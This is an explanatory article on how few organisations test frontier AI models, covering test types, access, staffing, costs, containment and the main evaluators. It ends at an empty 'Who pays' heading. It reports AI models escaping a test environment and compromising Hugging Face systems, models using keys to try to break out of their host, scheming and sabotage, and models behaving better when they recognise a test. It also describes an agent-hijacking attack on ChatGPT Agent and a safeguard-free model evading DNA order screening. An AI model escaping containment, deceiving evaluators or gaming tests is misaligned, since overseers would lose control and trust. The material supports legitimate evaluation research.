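# Supplier concentration among third-party evaluators of frontier AI

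## What third-party evaluation is and why the number of evaluators matters

Third-party evaluation of frontier AI is the testing of frontier models and their developers by outside organisations. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their own models before release and report the results in a system card, a document published with the model. System cards often include findings from outside evaluators, which may be companies, nonprofits or government institutes. Supplier concentration is the degree to which a few of these evaluators do most of the third-party testing.

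Outside testing is only a few years old. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4, released in 2023. In March 2024 METR, a nonprofit with 20 employees, was the only safety-testing organisation to have partnered with leading AI companies, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed developers a year later, OpenAI named the US and UK government institutes and, as examples of private testers, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now Irregular).

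Events in 2026 raised demand for third-party evaluation. In July, OpenAI models under internal test escaped their isolated environment and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents, an arrangement known as embedded evaluation. In October Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access, and that SecureBio and Accenture were also working as evaluators (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). A month later OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as evaluators (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). METR is on both lists, and it has fewer than 50 full-time staff (CNBC,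 *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

Governments have also begun to rely on outside evaluators. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for independent external evaluation in specified circumstances, and six US technology companies pledged in a voluntary White House accord of September 2026 to work with an external auditor or evaluator. Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028 (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). Yet most evaluators have only the same access as ordinary users. Brundage and colleagues found that developers give early or privileged access, which the most demanding tests require, to only a select few evaluators.

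### Four kinds of evaluation

A capability test measures what a model can do, for example whether it can break into a computer network. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a common format, the capture-the-flag challenge. Testers connect the model to software tools and have it look for a "flag" hidden in a target system, and a program scores the attempt. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because the model may lack the skill or the testers may not have drawn it out with the right instructions, tools or extra training. To fit tight timetables, the institute begins with automated tests that take a few days. If those produce a worrying result, it moves on to probing by experts. The most intensive tests are studies that compare people working with and without the model, which can take several weeks.

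Propensity tests examine what a model tends to do, including things nobody asked of it. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, sabotage and "in-context scheming", in which a model covertly pursues a goal that conflicts with what its developer or user wants. Propensity can be hard to separate from capability. In December 2024 Apollo found that several frontier models could scheme when researchers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal, but this does not show how often they would scheme without the nudge. Propensity tests also have a problem of their own, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody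 is watching.

In a safeguard test, evaluators assume the model has the dangerous ability and try to defeat the protections around it, such as refusals, filters and monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. These tests have become more important as models have improved. Developers used to justify a release by pointing to low scores on dangerous tasks. Lawrence Chan, then at METR, explained in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that once models can do those tasks, the case for release has to rest on the safeguards.

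An audit covers a company's practices as well as its models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each developer, then a public one after the developers had approved which confidential facts it could disclose. Brundage and colleagues reserve "frontier AI auditing" for a stricter process, in which outsiders with deep and secure access to non-public information verify a developer's safety claims and judge its practices against standards. They concluded that nobody was doing this in full as of December 2025. Most outside work tested models' capabilities and, increasingly, their propensities, while assessments of safety culture and risk governance were rare.

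These differences matter when counting evaluators, because an organisation that is good at one kind of work may be unable to replace one that does another. OpenAI's embedded programme has four assessors, each with a different job. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo looks for models that covertly work against their developer's intentions, Goodfire analyses the inner workings of models during training, and METR concentrates on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. If Transluce withdrew, OpenAI would still have three assessors, but possibly none ready to do that review.

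### Concentration, independence, quality and capacity

Concentration among evaluators of frontier AI is a concern because many people depend on few sources of evidence. This concern is easy to confuse with complaints about independence, quality or capacity. It also differs from economists' usual worry about concentration, which is that a few sellers can raise prices. Economists measure concentration from market shares, for instance with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares. Evaluators don't have that power over developers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", since they decide who gets access and on what terms.

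An evaluator's independence depends on its ties to the developer it judges. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists several such ties, including reliance on regular contracts from a single AI company, equity in a developer, and the prospect of a later job there. Adding evaluators does not remove these ties. OpenAI chose four assessors, but in many cases it approves each member of their teams and can choose which staff they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Only two of the four seem free to talk to employees at all, the researcher Sydney Von Arx said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. A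 sole evaluator, meanwhile, could be independent if it had its own endowment, no stake in any developer and full control over what it publishes. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, lists independence and the use of multiple evaluation organisations as separate conditions.

A test is good if it measures what the tester claims and its results hold outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that accuracy falls as systems become more complex. If she is right, adding evaluators who use today's methods would produce more doubtful results. The number of evaluators does not determine the quality of their tests, since even a sole evaluator might run the best test available.

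Capacity is the total amount of testing that evaluators can deliver. A market of thirty two-person groups would be unconcentrated but have very little capacity, while one large laboratory could have staff to spare. Testers' most concrete complaints are about shortages. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some said they now get days with a model instead of weeks, and researchers often share a single connection with a usage cap. NPR reports that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days to test the model Astra, but SecureBio received four. Several evaluators have adopted a standard that says at least 20 are often necessary. More staff would not have given SecureBio the missing days, because the developer controlled the timetable. The evaluator's headcount matters more in embedded work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), for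 example, commits six people to OpenAI for four months.

In practice, the problems affect one another. Too little capacity lowered the quality of the work when METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face incident. They had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below that of human researchers. According to CNBC, METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. That should add capacity to the field, but it will also increase concentration if METR grows faster than its peers.

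### The argument for concern

The case for treating concentration as a risk in its own right has four premises:

1. Few organisations can carry out a given test.
2. Important decisions rely on the results.
3. A fault in one supplier, or in one method that several suppliers share, reaches several developers.
4. No substitute is ready in time.

The argument works only if all four conditions hold for the same test. For example, a shortage of organisations able to test biological capabilities matters little if no release decision depends on their findings. A fault that affects several developers does limited damage if another evaluator can rerun the tests that week.

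System cards are the obvious place to look for evidence that few organisations can do a given test. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 conference paper, maps the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and classes 68% of them as internal. The outside evaluators are few, and the same ones recur across developers. This could be because few organisations can do the tests, or because developers go back to organisations they know. Stronger evidence of a shortage would be a developer looking for a second supplier and finding none. Comparable results from two or more organisations testing the same model with similar access would be evidence against a shortage. The record is also incomplete, since some developers use outside evaluators without naming them, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

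We can judge whether people rely on an evaluation by what they do with the result. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the UK and US government institutes that uncovered safety problems, which developers then fixed before release. More cases like these, or a release that a developer postponed because of an outside finding, would support the second premise. Releases that went ahead on internal results alone, or over an evaluator's objection, would weaken it. Developers' written commitments allow either course. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's policy, which provides for external testing "as appropriate", and OpenAI's, which provides for it "when available and feasible". Evaluators have not always wanted others to rely heavily on their findings either. The AI Security Institute considered the science too young for outside tests to certify that a system is safe.

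Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault makes several supposedly separate tests fail together. The fault may lie with a supplier, for example one that has failed to isolate its evaluation environment (the computers and networks in which a test runs) from real systems. It may also lie in a method. If the answers to a public benchmark have leaked into training data, they will inflate the scores of every model trained on them, whichever organisation runs the test. Confirming the third premise would require tracing a single fault to wrong results or actual harm at two or more developers. The leading candidate is the 2026 failures in tests run by Irregular, which affected four developers. Evidence that such faults usually stay with one developer, or that developers' own checks catch them first, would weaken the premise. A shared supplier also has advantages. Brundage and colleagues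 argue that evaluators who work with several companies can notice patterns that no single company sees and carry good practice from one to the next.

Whether a substitute is ready in time depends on how long a newcomer needs and how long the developer allows. Outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR. In that time, a replacement would have to agree terms, meet the developer's security requirements and adapt its tests. Embedded work takes longer to arrange. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made his pledge on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The company announced its agreements nine weeks later, some of them with organisations it had worked with before. Some of those weeks may have been spent bargaining over access, so records of the time from first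 contact to first usable result would better show how fast a new evaluator could start. The fourth premise would be false for a given test if a developer lost a supplier but still had a substitute's results before the planned release. Because the developer chooses the release date, the premise would also be false if it held the model back until the substitute had finished.

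## What an organisation needs to test a frontier model

A developer can replace an evaluator at short notice only if another organisation can do the same test. An organisation can run a frontier evaluation if it can carry out a specific test on a specific unreleased model and deliver a usable result before the decision that depends on it. This takes specialist staff, computing power, secure facilities, private test material and time, as well as a developer willing to give access to its model. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, says in its account of how members use outside assessors that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. This shortage partly reflects the members' own choices about whom to admit, but the work is also hard.

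### A cyber evaluation from start to finish

The evaluators first choose a threat, because a developer could not tell from a general hacking score which protections a model needs. OpenAI, for example, places a model at its Critical level for cybersecurity if the model can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. A model also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. Testing for the first ability requires real, well-protected software, and testing for the second requires a whole network to attack.

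Next they build the target. Early cyber tests used multiple-choice questions, and later ones borrowed puzzles from hacking competitions. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* argues that isolated tasks are no longer enough, because a real attacker has to chain many of them together. A simulated network might therefore contain several machines, user accounts, passwords and defences, with a route from an outside connection to a protected system. Its builders have to know that the route works and that there are no accidental shortcuts. When Irregular announced its scenarios, it reported that no model it had tried could complete them, though this is a supplier's claim about its own product. Others also see a need for harder tests. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that his company's AI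 agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

The evaluators then need a version of the model with reduced safeguards, because otherwise a low score may only mean that the model refused the tasks. Removing the filters that run outside the model may not be enough, since models also learn in training to refuse some requests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, assessed GPT-5.5 after OpenAI had switched off the biological content filters. The model still refused so many steps of a protein-design test that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the test (SecureBio, 2026).

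For the next model, OpenAI also supplied a "railfree" version, which had neither the filters nor the learned refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a task in which the model designs genetic sequences that evade the checks DNA suppliers run on their orders. The version intended for release refused the task. The railfree version got the highest score SecureBio had recorded, although its method would be inconvenient for a criminal to use. An evaluator with access only to the release version could not have reported this ability.

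In a cyber test, the model also needs tools, which typically include a command line, programs for scanning a network, and software that feeds the results of each action back to the model so it can choose the next one. The evaluators limit how much computing each attempt may use and how many attempts the model gets. If they can't afford high enough limits, they may underestimate the model's ability.

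Before the first run, evaluators cut the environment off from real systems, remove any working passwords or keys, and set up ways to record every action and stop the test. Slater told Axios that his company sees models use keys within their reach to try to break out onto the cloud machine that hosts them. A closed network therefore has to withstand the same skills that evaluators are trying to elicit.

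Scoring is partly automatic. A program can confirm that the model reached a protected file, but a person may have to read the record to see whether it got there by a real attack or through a mistake in the test. Results vary from run to run, so evaluators repeat the attempts. They may also give credit for partial progress. Slater would also like tests to measure the effort and cost of a successful attack. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with both automated benchmarks and expert assessments.

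The report should let a reader judge how much the score means. SecureBio promises to disclose which model versions it had and for how long, which tools it used, and whether its access was sufficient. Developers may see the report before publication and point out confidential business information, but they may not remove unfavourable results. SecureBio also withholds details that could help someone cause harm, and a cyber evaluator would have to withhold details of working attacks for the same reason.

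### A test for deception

A team that can do all of this may still be unable to test for deception. Apollo Research, working inside OpenAI, is examining four claims that Mowshowitz lists from OpenAI's announcement: training did not reward the model for subverting its developer, strong tests do not bring out subversion, models have not attempted it during internal use, and any reasoning behind it would be detectable. A simulated network would not settle the claim about training, for which Apollo needs training data, records of how OpenAI intervened in training, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages. For the claim about internal use, it needs access to OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviour they have flagged.

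The version of the model that evaluators need can also depend on what they are testing. Cyber testers want refusals removed so they can see what the model can do. Evaluators studying its tendencies usually want the model as the developer will run it, since removing learned refusals could change the behaviour they are studying.

Making tests realistic is also a different problem for frontier models, because their behaviour can depend on who they appear to be talking to. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed the apparent user. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce,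 says this is no longer visible in newer models. Evaluators therefore need people who can write believable scenarios and interpret a model's reasoning, or examine its internal workings when the reasoning reveals nothing.

A program cannot score the result the way it can check whether a model has captured a file. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. The evaluators have to argue from several kinds of incomplete evidence, much of it held by the developer.

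### Access at the developer's discretion

Developers give evaluators access to unreleased models voluntarily, so an evaluator that wants to test the next model has a reason to avoid offending them. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side", and he attributed short testing periods and limited connections to the same cause. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its use of computing power it does not fully pay for encourage a cordial relationship with AI companies.

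AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, has not removed the pressure on evaluators to please developers so that they are invited back. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that it cannot, and gives a hypothetical example of an evaluator who writes a favourable report partly for fear of losing future invitations. His argument is about incentives and does not show that any real evaluator has softened a finding. The same incentives also make it harder for new evaluators to enter, because a newcomer needs a record of good work to earn a developer's trust and can build only part of that record on public models.

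A developer can still limit what an evaluator sees after the two have signed an agreement. METR proposed in October 2026 that outside researchers ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI's agreement with METR a month later covered less than this, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that Mother Jones found. Apollo accepted that OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. These grounds may be reasonable in a given case, but the developer decides when they apply.

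Evaluators also need to talk to a developer's staff. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them nothing. Someone inside the company has to explain which documents matter. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CNBC. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that fear is widespread, evaluators will learn less from interviews.

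A law could remove some of this discretion. Draft EU rules from 2026 specify what the European Commission may demand when it evaluates a general-purpose model, including the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access the developer's own employees have. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed this as a way to avoid long legal battles over access. But the powers belong to the Commission, so they would help an outside evaluator only when it works on the Commission's behalf.

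### Too few people with the right skills

An organisation needs people who understand both frontier models and the danger being tested for, and money cannot quickly produce them. The Frontier Model Forum says experts who combine deep knowledge of a subject with skill in drawing out a model's abilities are scarce, and it thinks the field needs dedicated training programmes to produce more. SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 gives an idea of the expertise required. In addition to its automated tests, three SecureBio staff with doctorates and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience in virology and microbiology questioned the model for about 22 hours in total.

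Audits need a wider range of people. Chiodo argues that an audit team must include every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. A narrow capability test could do without this, but requiring it for a full audit of a large developer would rule out most small evaluators.

Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, identifies finding staff as the chief obstacle to strong outside oversight and reports that training people may take longer than many realise. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told her that "there are very few people who are asking and capable of answering" the technical and governance questions involved. Demand may soon rise, as a Massachusetts bill would require annual compliance audits and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. If each evaluation took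 as much work as Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, which occupies six people for four months, a single developer would need six evaluators all year round. Less thorough evaluations would need fewer people, but the bill's supporters want rigorous ones.

Irwin relies mainly on the judgement of people who work in the field or want it to grow, and figures for vacancies or hiring times would strengthen the evidence. But the small size of existing teams supports Irwin's conclusion. Irwin reports that six METR staff were to receive employee-like access to Anthropic. METR has fewer than 50 staff, so those six are more than a tenth of the organisation. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask", although she did not think the difficulty insurmountable.

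### Computing power and private tests

Computing costs rise with the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each and the length of each attempt. In its protein-design test, SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 on nine tasks at least 20 times each, a total of at least 180 runs for one part of one assessment. A cyber scenario with a long chain of attacks can use far more computing per run than a question with a short answer. Some testers told Axios that the cost of building accurate tests of security skills is becoming prohibitive. Developers can reduce an evaluator's costs by providing free access to the model. SecureBio also asks some companies to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the results. An evaluator cannot lift a developer's usage caps by paying more.

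Tests also have to be new to the model. If the answers were in its training data, its score will partly reflect memorisation. To guard against this, SecureBio keeps some tasks to itself and compares results on them with results on tasks it has shared. It also marks its test files with distinctive strings of text that make leaks easier to detect, and gives developers only summary scores so that they cannot train towards particular questions. These precautions mean that a new evaluator cannot borrow an established one's best material, so it has to write its own and keep writing more as models improve.

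Test material for cybersecurity can be expensive. Chris Canal, chief executive of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios in July 2026 that a client wanted a harder version of a popular benchmark, one that required models to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To do this responsibly, he said, he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million, not including the cost of building a network and running the models. Each flaw would lose its value for the test once its details became public.

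Writing software with deliberate flaws costs evaluators less than buying real flaws, but it may be a poorer guide to what a model could do to real systems. One frontier company told Canal that its model could search the open internet for new flaws. That would save the purchase price, but a model with hacking skills would then be running outside the closed environment that makes such tests acceptable.

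### Secure premises and containment

An evaluator needs security that stops intruders from using the model and stops the model from accessing outside systems. Someone who stole the evaluator's login could misuse a model without safeguards even if its weights never left the developer. The Frontier Model Forum expects assessors to prove that they can handle privileged access before they receive it, through strict data handling, confidentiality agreements and access controls, and to receive only the information they need. These requirements are sensible, but small groups may struggle to meet them, and the developer judges whether they have.

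OpenAI now applies stricter security measures to its internal use of Astra and similar models, including tighter isolation, encryption of checkpoints, and monitoring of everything the model does, including its written reasoning. OpenAI introduced these measures for its own operations, not as a condition for every outside tester, but a developer would have trouble justifying much weaker protection at an evaluator that runs the same model without its safeguards.

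Containment equipment is easier to buy than to operate, because staff have to configure it, look for ways a model could escape and watch the runs. OpenAI's models escaped an internal test in July 2026, and Irregular, an experienced supplier, also had isolation failures that year. A new evaluator that can afford a secure laboratory could therefore still need months of practice before a developer should trust it with a cyber test.

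### Time

SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, a fifth of the 20 that AEF-1 says are often necessary. SecureBio also reduced the scope of its assessment, NPR reports.

The usual notice of 10 to 14 days makes the standard almost impossible to meet. If those are calendar days, they include at most ten business days. An established evaluator can use that time to run tests it has already built, but a newcomer may need it to prepare.

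Evaluators can do some useful work in a short period. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026 and completed several automated tests and its expert interviews. It did not systematically check whether determined users could get round the model's safeguards. This might be enough for a developer that wants a quick comparison with earlier models, but it would not be enough for one seeking proof that its safeguards work.

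Starting tests during training would help, but only the developer can give evaluators access that early. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, has argued that public release is no longer the important point at which to prevent harm, because a model could cause damage during training or internal tests. Starting earlier would also give evaluators more time, although they would have to repeat some tests on the final version.

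### Which barriers money can remove

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that to a degree "the problem, as always, is money". He is clearly right about some of the barriers. With enough money, an evaluator could probably rent computing power, buy unpublished flaws, commission new tasks and equip secure premises within a few months. METR's recent fundraising shows that at least a well-known organisation can also raise the money quickly.

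An evaluator can solve its own staff shortage by hiring from another evaluator, but this doesn't increase the number of evaluation staff overall and may leave the other evaluator unable to run its tests. Recruiting from developers or from established fields such as cybersecurity does increase the supply, though these recruits may need to learn how to evaluate models, and new entrants need even more time to learn.

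Evaluators also need access that funding can't secure without a developer's consent. Developers decide who receives a version without safeguards, how fast testers may use it, which employees they may question and when testing begins. Governments could compel developers to grant some of this access, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that legal mandates are needed to change the balance of power. Governments also control the classified knowledge that certain tests require. They could do some of the testing themselves while private capacity grows, as US Representative Sara Jacobs proposes in a bill she described to Irwin.

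### A checklist for deciding who is able

The answer should apply to one kind of test, one model and one deadline. An organisation counts as able if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Has it completed this kind of test on a recent frontier model, using a method that outsiders can examine?
2. Does it have staff who know both the danger and the testing of models, and who are free to start?
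3. Will the developer provide the version, records and people that this test requires, or does a law oblige it to?
4. Can the evaluator afford the planned number of runs, and will the developer's usage limits allow them?
5. Does it have test material that the model has not seen and that is hard enough to separate strong models from weak ones?
6. Has someone other than the environment's builders checked that the model cannot reach real systems, and will people watch the runs?
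7. Can it deliver a result before the decision that depends on it?

An organisation that lacks only access to a model could test it as soon as the developer grants that access. One that lacks experienced staff or private tests probably won't be able to help with the next release, even if the developer cooperates. The list omits independence because an evaluator with close ties to a developer may still be technically capable. Regulators have reason to require both capability and independence, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* covers qualifications and independence.

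## Which organisations do the testing

Most organisations that test frontier models are small and specialise in one kind of danger. CNBC (2026) reports that most of these small groups are nonprofits, and that larger firms such as the consulting company Accenture also work in the field. The table lists twelve private evaluators and the British and American government institutes, ordered by what each mainly tests. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

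| Main subject of tests | Organisation | Legal form | Latest staff and funding | Who pays | Known agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, company-wide risk | METR | Nonprofit | Fewer than 50 full-time staff; about $71 million in commitments over six months | Donors | Embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Scheming | Apollo Research | Research organisation with a software product | – | UK institute, for past work | Embedded at OpenAI |
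| Alignment, model behaviour | Transluce | Nonprofit | – | – | Embedded at OpenAI |
| Inner workings of models | Goodfire | Company | – | – | Embedded at OpenAI |
| Monitoring and control of AI agents | Redwood Research | Nonprofit | – | – | 2026 pilot at OpenAI |
| Cyber | Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) | Company | Reportedly about 35 staff and $80 million raised | – | Tests for OpenAI and Anthropic |
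| Cyber, loss of control | Palisade Research | Nonprofit | – | – | – |
| Biology | SecureBio | Nonprofit | – | Some developers cover its costs | Embedded at Anthropic; tests for OpenAI |
| Safeguards | Gray Swan | Company | – | – | – |
| Performance in particular industries | Vals AI | Company | About 30 staff; $40 million funding round | Investors | – |
| Tests built to order | EquiStamp | Company | – | Clients | – |
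| Several domains | Faculty | Part of Accenture | Accenture has about 799,000 staff; Faculty – | Anthropic | Embedded at Anthropic |
| Several, including cyber and biology | UK AI Security Institute | Government | – | Taxpayers | Voluntary agreement with OpenAI |
| Several, including cyber and biology | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Government | – | Taxpayers | Voluntary agreement with OpenAI |

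More funding for evaluators does not always lead to more testing for dangerous capabilities. Vals AI grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026, and its August funding round was more than half the size of METR's commitments. But its benchmarks measure how well models perform in particular industries, which would be little help to a developer worried that its model could hack into a power company.

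### METR, Apollo and Irregular do different work

METR is known for measuring autonomy, meaning how long a task a model can complete without human help. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. OpenAI included this measure in its outside tests of GPT-5. METR's *Featured Research* lists 15 capability evaluations since March 2023, some covering more than one model. METR did 12 of them in partnership with developers, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered Chinese models and had no company involvement.

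METR also reviews how developers assess their own risks. Of the seven reviews and investigations it lists since October 2025, four concern only Anthropic, and two of those four review Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. This work depends less on release dates than capability testing does. METR designed its Frontier Risk Report to assess whole companies rather than single models, and plans to repeat it periodically. A developer that lost access to METR a week before a launch would therefore miss the capability test more than the reviews. METR intends to spend part of its new funding on studying autonomous capabilities, so its growth may add more to its existing speciality than to the range of tests it can offer.

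Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming by AI models, but testing for it is no longer its first priority. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) ranks evaluations second to what Apollo calls the science of scheming, the study of how training might produce scheming in future models. Apollo's reason is that testing today's models cannot show what the next generation will do. It still tests models, and two months later it published an assessment comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints.

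Apollo is growing, but it will not necessarily run proportionally more scheming tests, because its other work also needs staff. In May 2026 it planned to expand its San Francisco office from three people to more than ten by the end of the year, and it was about to open another office in Washington. Some of the new hires will run evaluations. Apollo also has a governance team and a monitoring team, and it offers a product called Watcher that lets companies observe their coding agents and block unwanted actions.

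Irregular tests cyber abilities. Its paper *A Frontier Fortnight*, written in late 2025, reports that it evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that year, as well as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. It also built network simulations to test the cyber abilities of the GPT-5 family. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic used Irregular's scoring framework, SOLVE, to measure how well the model found software flaws and wrote attacks on them. A developer can thus depend on Irregular for part of a test as well as for a whole one. This list of work shows that two leading developers used Irregular repeatedly until at least late 2025. In 2026, failures in its tests affected four developers.

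The figures for Irregular's size are less well supported than those for METR. Irregular reportedly has roughly 35 staff and has raised $80 million, but its account of its work for developers includes neither number. If these figures are right, Irregular is well funded but has few staff.

None of these three could readily take over another's work. When OpenAI arranged outside tests of GPT-5, it treated autonomy, deception and offensive cybersecurity as separate areas, along with the planning of laboratory experiments. METR or Apollo would need target networks and people who know how to attack them in order to replace Irregular. The work of METR and Apollo overlaps more, because METR also studies behaviour that could spoil a test, such as a model hiding its abilities. But a developer that swapped one for the other would still get different tests, and would probably have trouble comparing the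 results with those for its previous model.

### The other evaluators

Redwood Research, Transluce and Goodfire work in fields close to Apollo's but use different methods. Redwood studies how a developer can keep control of AI agents even if the agents try to get round its safeguards. Transluce examines how models behave and whether a developer's own alignment tests are good enough. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the analysis of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. A full investigation of deception might use all of these skills, but an expert in one is not necessarily competent in the others.

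Fewer private organisations work on cyber abilities. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, studies AI hacking and models that resist human control, and EquiStamp builds evaluations for clients. Both are natural candidates to do more cyber testing, though neither appears to have a public record of pre-release cyber tests comparable to Irregular's. Gray Swan, known for public contests in which people try to break models' safeguards, has related skills, but persuading a model to ignore its rules takes different expertise from building a realistic company network for it to attack. In biology, SecureBio is the only private specialist in the table, and the nearest substitutes are the two government institutes.

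Some evaluators outside the table have also begun to test frontier models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini by AVERI, the nonprofit that designs audit standards. The test kept AVERI's questions hidden from Google and the model's weights hidden from AVERI. The parties approved the test code, and the encrypted questions and the weights then went into a protected computing environment at Google, where the hardware proved that the approved code was running. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers, and it gave Google a confidential report. The test did not produce a safety score for Gemini.

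The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private questions, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. This technique could make it easier for newcomers to test models whose developers don't trust them with the weights, and for evaluators to protect their private questions. It works better for a list of prompts than for a cyber test, where the model needs tools and a network and someone has to watch what it does.

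### The government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI test for a wider range of risks than most private evaluators. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes joint work on safeguards against biological misuse and on the security of AI products. In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. Early access helped CAISI understand the system, and it later tested the released version by attacking it.

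Its team found two previously unknown security flaws. At first it thought OpenAI's other defences would stop attackers from using them. It then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

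CAISI has looked for flaws in OpenAI's products and has separately measured whether OpenAI's models can find flaws in other people's products. By September 2025 it had been evaluating the models' cyber and chemical-biological capabilities for more than a year. This experience makes it a plausible substitute for Irregular, at least at OpenAI. But its agreement with OpenAI is voluntary, and a developer that needs faster testing cannot pay a government institute to hire more people. The institute may also have other priorities.

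The British institute does its own tests and also supports private evaluators. METR lists the institute among its donors, and Apollo Research reported in an account of its early work that the institute had contracted it to develop deception evaluations. Such support helps small groups survive without depending on developers, but it also means that a cut in one government budget could reduce both public and private testing.

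### Who pays

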